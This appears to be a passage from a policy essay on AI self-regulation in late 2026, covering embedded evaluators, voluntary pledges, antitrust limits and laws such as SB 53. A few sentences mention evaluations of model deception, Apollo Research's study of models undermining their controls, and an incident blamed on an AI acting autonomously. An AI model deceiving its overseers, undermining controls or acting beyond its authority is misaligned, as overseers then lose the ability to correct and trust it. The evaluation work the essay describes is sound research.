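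A simplified calculation shows how much is enough. Suppose a law would give the public protection worth b, and companies already provide protection worth v. A campaign for the law costs k and succeeds with probability p, so it would gain the public p(b − v) on average. People won't campaign if this is no more than k, so companies can prevent the law by providing

**v = b − k/p.**

If b is 100 and k is 20, the amount depends on how likely a campaign is to succeed:

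| Chance that a campaign succeeds | Voluntary protection that prevents it |
|---|---|
| 100% | 80 |
| 50% | 60 |
| 25% | 20 |
| 20% or less | 0 |

Companies do most when the threat is strongest, but they always do less than the law would have required. The public doesn't necessarily lose from this gap, which is the main worry about self-regulation. If companies did nothing, a campaign with a 50% chance of success would bring the public 30 on average after its costs, less than the 60 that companies would offer to prevent it. Maxwell and colleagues likewise found conditions under which self-regulation benefits both sides, once they counted the cost of influencing policy.

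Maxwell and colleagues also tested the theory on US data about toxic chemicals. Companies cut their releases more where conservation groups had more members, and the researchers took higher membership as a sign of a greater threat of regulation. But membership may also reflect how much local customers and employees care about pollution, so concern for reputation could explain some of the effect.

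The simplified calculation assumes that companies keep providing the protection after the campaigners give up. A chimney filter usually stays in place, but an AI company can rewrite a safety policy at any time.

*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) followed US industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Some had committed to look for their own violations and report them to the regulator. These plants were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to follow through if they had committed under an explicit threat of sanctions or had a poor record of obeying the law.

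This result is consistent with Maxwell and colleagues, who studied why companies act before a law exists. A threat can persuade a reluctant manager to sign a commitment, but that manager may then do as little as possible. Regulators may also have threatened the plants they trusted least, which would make threats look less effective than they were. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can make use of companies' better motives but can't replace ordinary enforcement.

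In the United States, AI companies have faced little threat of a federal law, because President Trump opposes one and Congress has not agreed on any. Duball calls the Joint Commitment of September 2026 a stopgap until legislation, but it could also make legislation seem less urgent. The threat may now be growing. LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that companies had started pitching proposals to the Congress that Democrats will lead from January 2027. A bill would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

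### Evaluators inside the companies

AI developers have no inspectors like those who watched those plants, but two developers have begun to let in evaluators they choose themselves. Outside checks can make a promise more credible by raising the chance that a company gets caught breaking it. In the earlier example of a $6 million promise, keeping the promise paid better than breaking it only if the chance of getting caught was above 30%.

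On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR staff "employee-like access". Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that they can publish their conclusions without an Anthropic veto, but Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive information.

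Anthropic explained its reasoning in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some details would help criminals or competitors, so it wants outsiders to see the evidence and report their conclusions. It thinks evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess. Anthropic also works with two other evaluators, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

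OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised similar access in September. On November 16 the company named four assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The fullest public account of the terms is Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect behavior such as deception. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project on whether models try to undermine the controls on them. The terms differ from Anthropic's in several ways:

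| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six weeks, with staff whom OpenAI approves | Six people for four months |
| Access | "Employee-like", including internal tools | A handful of models, selected tests and past records. OpenAI decides on requests for more | Selected models, training records and researchers |
| Right to publish | Publishes its risk assessments | Publishes a report, but no results about models that OpenAI uses only internally | Publishes two reports, but can't use what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
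| Company's control | No veto, but can require redactions | Can request redactions of non-public information | Can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable |

Transluce wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, made a similar criticism in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and only two seem free to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to tell OpenAI before they discuss anything substantial. This could discourage the employees who know most about a problem from coming forward. Saunders knew about OpenAI's weak access controls because he worked there, and an evaluator would most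 likely learn of a similar problem through a private conversation with an employee.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. OpenAI and Transluce already plan a fuller assessment in early 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the program because nobody had forced OpenAI to start it, but argued that it fell short of Altman's promise. OpenAI presented the program as a way of meeting the White House commitments and didn't mention Altman's promise.

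The assessors also differ in independence. Transluce is not accepting payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models, will write mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to make improvements. This work may well make the models safer, but it does less to inform outsiders.

An early report on Anthropic shows how much redaction can matter. On November 5, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and explain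 where it had relied on redacted evidence.

That right to explain is important. Suppose an evaluator would discover half of a company's broken promises, but the company could keep half of those discoveries secret. Outsiders would learn of only 25% of the broken promises, and the company in the earlier example would again benefit from breaking them. If the evaluator can say that the company removed something important, outsiders can at least be suspicious. But they can't tell a redaction that protects a trade secret from one that hides a failure, so they have to trust the evaluator's judgment.

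Under the Transluce agreement, an unredacted report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so OpenAI executives can't keep the full findings to themselves. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to this committee. This is a weaker check than a report to a regulator, because the committee is part of OpenAI's own governing structure.

Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Security researchers often accept such delays because announcing a flaw too early helps attackers. A delay is harder to justify when the finding is that a company broke a promise, since the public may want to know this even if the company has since fixed the problem.

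According to NPR, METR's report raised concerns that the leading companies were getting close to AI that can build more powerful AI without human help, and some people called for new rules. It is too early to know whether evaluators make companies keep more of their promises. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit, argued in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) that outside testers can't change what companies do unless somebody also requires the companies to fix what the testers find.

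### Three pledges without penalties

AI companies made or endorsed three sets of promises between September and December 2026, and none came with a penalty for breaking them.

| | Joint Commitment, September 29 | Paris Call, November 9 | Dumfries House Principles, December 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX | Nine, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI | People from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and others took part |
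| Who brought them together | The White House | French President Emmanuel Macron | King Charles III |
| A relatively specific promise | Hire an outside auditor by December 31 | Have a way to shut down models, including during training | Let people appeal to a human about the most consequential decisions |

In the Joint Commitment, each company promised four things: controls on what its models can do, staff with enough authority to oversee them, checks by outside evaluators, and a review by an independent committee of its board. The promise about staff was timely because, according to Duball, *The New York Times* reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI employees had raised security concerns months before the Hugging Face incident and that nobody had acted on them.

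The original text had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reported that the companies and a White House task force agreed on some in December. By December 31, each company must form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it must set minimum standards for those controls and "aim to" hold a meeting of the board committee.

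A deadline makes a broken promise easier to notice, as the one for publishing safety frameworks did after the Seoul summit. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet the December deadline just by signing a contract. LaCasse describes the deadlines as binding but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one.

The Paris Call covers more countries. The text in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, including those of France, Japan and the United Kingdom. Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate". They also promised to comply strictly with national authorities' safety standards, which means little in countries without such standards.

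As Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, the agreement sets no common limits on risk, so each developer can still decide for itself when a model is too dangerous. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacked teeth.

The Dumfries House Principles, named after the Scottish house where the talks began, are the vaguest of the three, with statements such as "Power carries responsibility and should not be unaccountable". The Ditchley Foundation, which ran the talks, explained in *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) that it did not mean the principles to prescribe a system of regulation. It also named the companies as participants rather than signatories, but LaCasse, citing the BBC, reported that they had signed. A company that later departs from the principles could therefore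 dispute that it ever promised to follow them.

Even vague principles may be useful. Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) suggests that journalists and campaigners could quote them against a company that, for instance, removed people's right to appeal to a human. But no organization checks whether companies follow them, and a company is easier to embarrass with a promise tied to a date than with a statement of values.

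### A standards body modeled on finance

In a July 2026 essay, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led standards body for AI, like FINRA, which regulates stockbrokers. It would test advanced models before release. The talks among Google, OpenAI and Anthropic about a joint body grew out of the essay, according to Rubio-Licht, and had started before the alarming incidents that became public in September.

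A body of this type could solve two problems that the three pledges don't, by writing one set of limits for every member and imposing a penalty that doesn't depend on whether customers notice a violation. In the earlier example of ten chemical firms, a fine of more than $2 million would have been enough to keep each firm to the agreement. The nuclear industry's INPO worked partly because a regulator with the power to close plants backed it.

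Stockbrokers have to belong to FINRA, but an AI company that could leave the new body and keep selling its models would face no penalty worse than embarrassment. Leaving might have serious consequences if large customers and insurers insisted on membership, much as ISO 9000 spread because buyers required it. But a company could leave just before a finding that would damage it.

Elon Musk suggested that leading American and Chinese companies test each other's models before release. Rivals have the expertise and a strong motive to find faults, but they also have a motive to exaggerate them, and few companies would want a competitor to examine an unreleased product. Each company might also go easy on the others, hoping for the same in return.

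### What antitrust law allows

US antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If the leading developers agreed to stop sharing security information with a rival that had skipped its safety tests, the rival could call this an illegal boycott. An agreement to release models more slowly would be even riskier, because it would directly limit what customers can buy.

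Good intentions are not a complete defense under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional society defended its rule against engineers competing on price by arguing that clients who chose the cheapest engineer would end up with unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favor of competition, and an industry couldn't override that decision by claiming that competition was dangerous.

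Courts usually treat technical standards more leniently than agreements on price, but companies can misuse standards too. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel tubing for electrical wires had filled a standards meeting with people who would vote against plastic tubing, and the Supreme Court refused to exempt them from antitrust law. Companies whose models anyone can download might make a similar complaint if they couldn't meet safety standards written by their larger competitors.

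Competitors can also cooperate to provide less safety. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Each company had the technology to do better but knew the others wouldn't use it to win customers. If AI developers had a general exemption from antitrust law, they could quietly agree on weak safeguards as easily as on strong ones.

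On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division. They argued that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting slowing AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

The subscribers will probably find this hard to prove. Rivals who separately express the same opinion haven't necessarily agreed to anything, and American law generally lets companies campaign together for new regulation. But the suit could make executives more cautious about discussing a slowdown with each other. It also shows that some customers prefer faster progress to caution, which is a reason to doubt that customers will reward a company for waiting.

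Dario Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to let companies discuss safety, while Sam Altman said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. The US Chamber of Commerce (2026) asked antitrust experts about the issue in *AI & Antitrust*, and most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

Such guidance has a precedent from 2014, when the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission told companies that sharing information about cyberattacks was unlikely to break antitrust law if they did it properly. A similar statement could cover shared tests, ways of reporting incidents and warnings about dangerous models. It probably wouldn't be enough to protect an agreement to delay releases or punish a rival, since guidance doesn't change the law and private parties can still sue.

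Altman and Amodei may both be right, because they were concerned with different kinds of cooperation. A company can hire evaluators and improve its own safeguards without asking anyone, but a slowdown that binds several competitors needs much clearer legal permission. The industry would then need a law to regulate itself effectively. Congress could give a standards body that permission and have a government agency supervise it, as the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises FINRA.

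### How promises become duties

Governments can also turn a company's own promises into legal duties. California did this with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It applies its main duties to developers that train models with very large amounts of computing power and have annual revenue of more than $500 million. They have to:

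- publish a safety framework and follow it
- explain any important change to the framework within 30 days
- report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days
- give employees who are responsible for safety a way to raise concerns anonymously.

SB 53 requires a developer's framework to describe its thresholds and safeguards but doesn't specify what they must be. Legislators therefore don't have to decide how much a model may know about viruses, but a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less, as Anthropic seems to have done with its thinner framework for California. The law also doesn't require outside audits.

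The fine of up to $1 million per violation is small for these companies, which can earn that much in a year from about 4,200 subscribers paying $20 a month. But an official finding that a company broke its own rules could harm it far more by reducing trust, because it would be more convincing than an accusation from a rival or a campaign group. Here the law would work mainly by giving customers and investors better information.

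Private lawsuits may add to the pressure. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face incident, and Duball reports that the plaintiffs cite California's new law to argue that the company can't excuse itself by saying its AI acted autonomously.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, but gives little detail on how. The EU's code of practice, published in 2025, supplies that detail. Signing is voluntary, and a company that follows the code can use it to show that it obeys the Act. A company that doesn't sign, such as Meta, still has to obey the Act and may have to do more to prove it.

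Under the code, developers adopt a safety framework, as several had already done, and send the EU's AI Office a report on each model. The code also calls for independent outside evaluators in many cases, which SB 53 does not. Developers of general-purpose models can be fined up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $100 billion, the maximum fine would be $3 billion, or 3,000 times California's maximum for one violation.

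Letting evaluators work inside companies could also go from a voluntary promise to a legal requirement. OpenAI has backed the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal in the US House of Representatives that would require leading developers to let outside evaluators in, according to Rubio-Licht. OpenAI may have been more comfortable supporting a law because its competitors would have to accept evaluators too. The details would matter a great deal, since a law could require anything from six weeks of limited access to a permanent team with the right to read internal messages.

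### Voluntary norms or binding rules?

Companies can adopt a voluntary norm quickly. Anthropic admitted METR's staff about a month after Amodei promised to do so. By contrast, the EU's AI Act came into force more than three years after the European Commission proposed it in April 2021. During that time ChatGPT appeared, and lawmakers had to add rules for a kind of model that the original proposal barely covered.

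Voluntary norms are also easier to correct than laws. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological progress had made the recommendations of an earlier congressional report on AI obsolete, according to Duball. Similarly, Anthropic's quick tests of biological knowledge stopped being informative when its models began to pass most of them. If a law had required those tests in 2023, companies might still be running them.

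Developers know their own systems better than most officials do. President Trump defended self-policing partly on the grounds that frontier models are very complex and hard for outsiders to examine. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called the voluntary accord a positive step in many ways but noted that it left questions unanswered. But expertise doesn't make a company impartial about its own products, and METR's work suggests that outsiders can understand those products with enough access.

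Binding rules cover companies that would never volunteer. They also make being careful less of a competitive disadvantage, because a company no longer has to worry that its rivals will skip the same precaution. Conditions that tie a company's safeguards to those of its competitors would matter much less if every rival had to have the same safeguards.

Alex Pascal, the executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers can reduce the risks, since the harm from unsafe decisions falls on the public. This fits evidence that polluting companies lost little reputation by harming people who weren't their customers. Stuart Russell welcomed the Dumfries House Principles but told the BBC that recent cyberattacks showed companies can't go on as though they alone decide what happens. Bill Gates has asked Congress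 for a separate AI regulator.

Rules can fail too. A regulator may lack skilled staff or listen too closely to the largest companies, and a badly written law is hard to repeal. American rules also don't bind developers in China, so they can remove only some of the pressure of competition. Congress has already tried to override state AI laws, so SB 53 may not be permanent either.

The arguments from speed and flexibility are strongest for technical details, such as which tests a company should run, and much weaker for duties that don't depend on the latest technology. A company can report a serious incident or tell the truth about its safety tests however capable its models become, and the law can require this without choosing the tests. The law could also set a minimum for what a safety framework must contain, so that a company couldn't avoid legal trouble by promising almost nothing.
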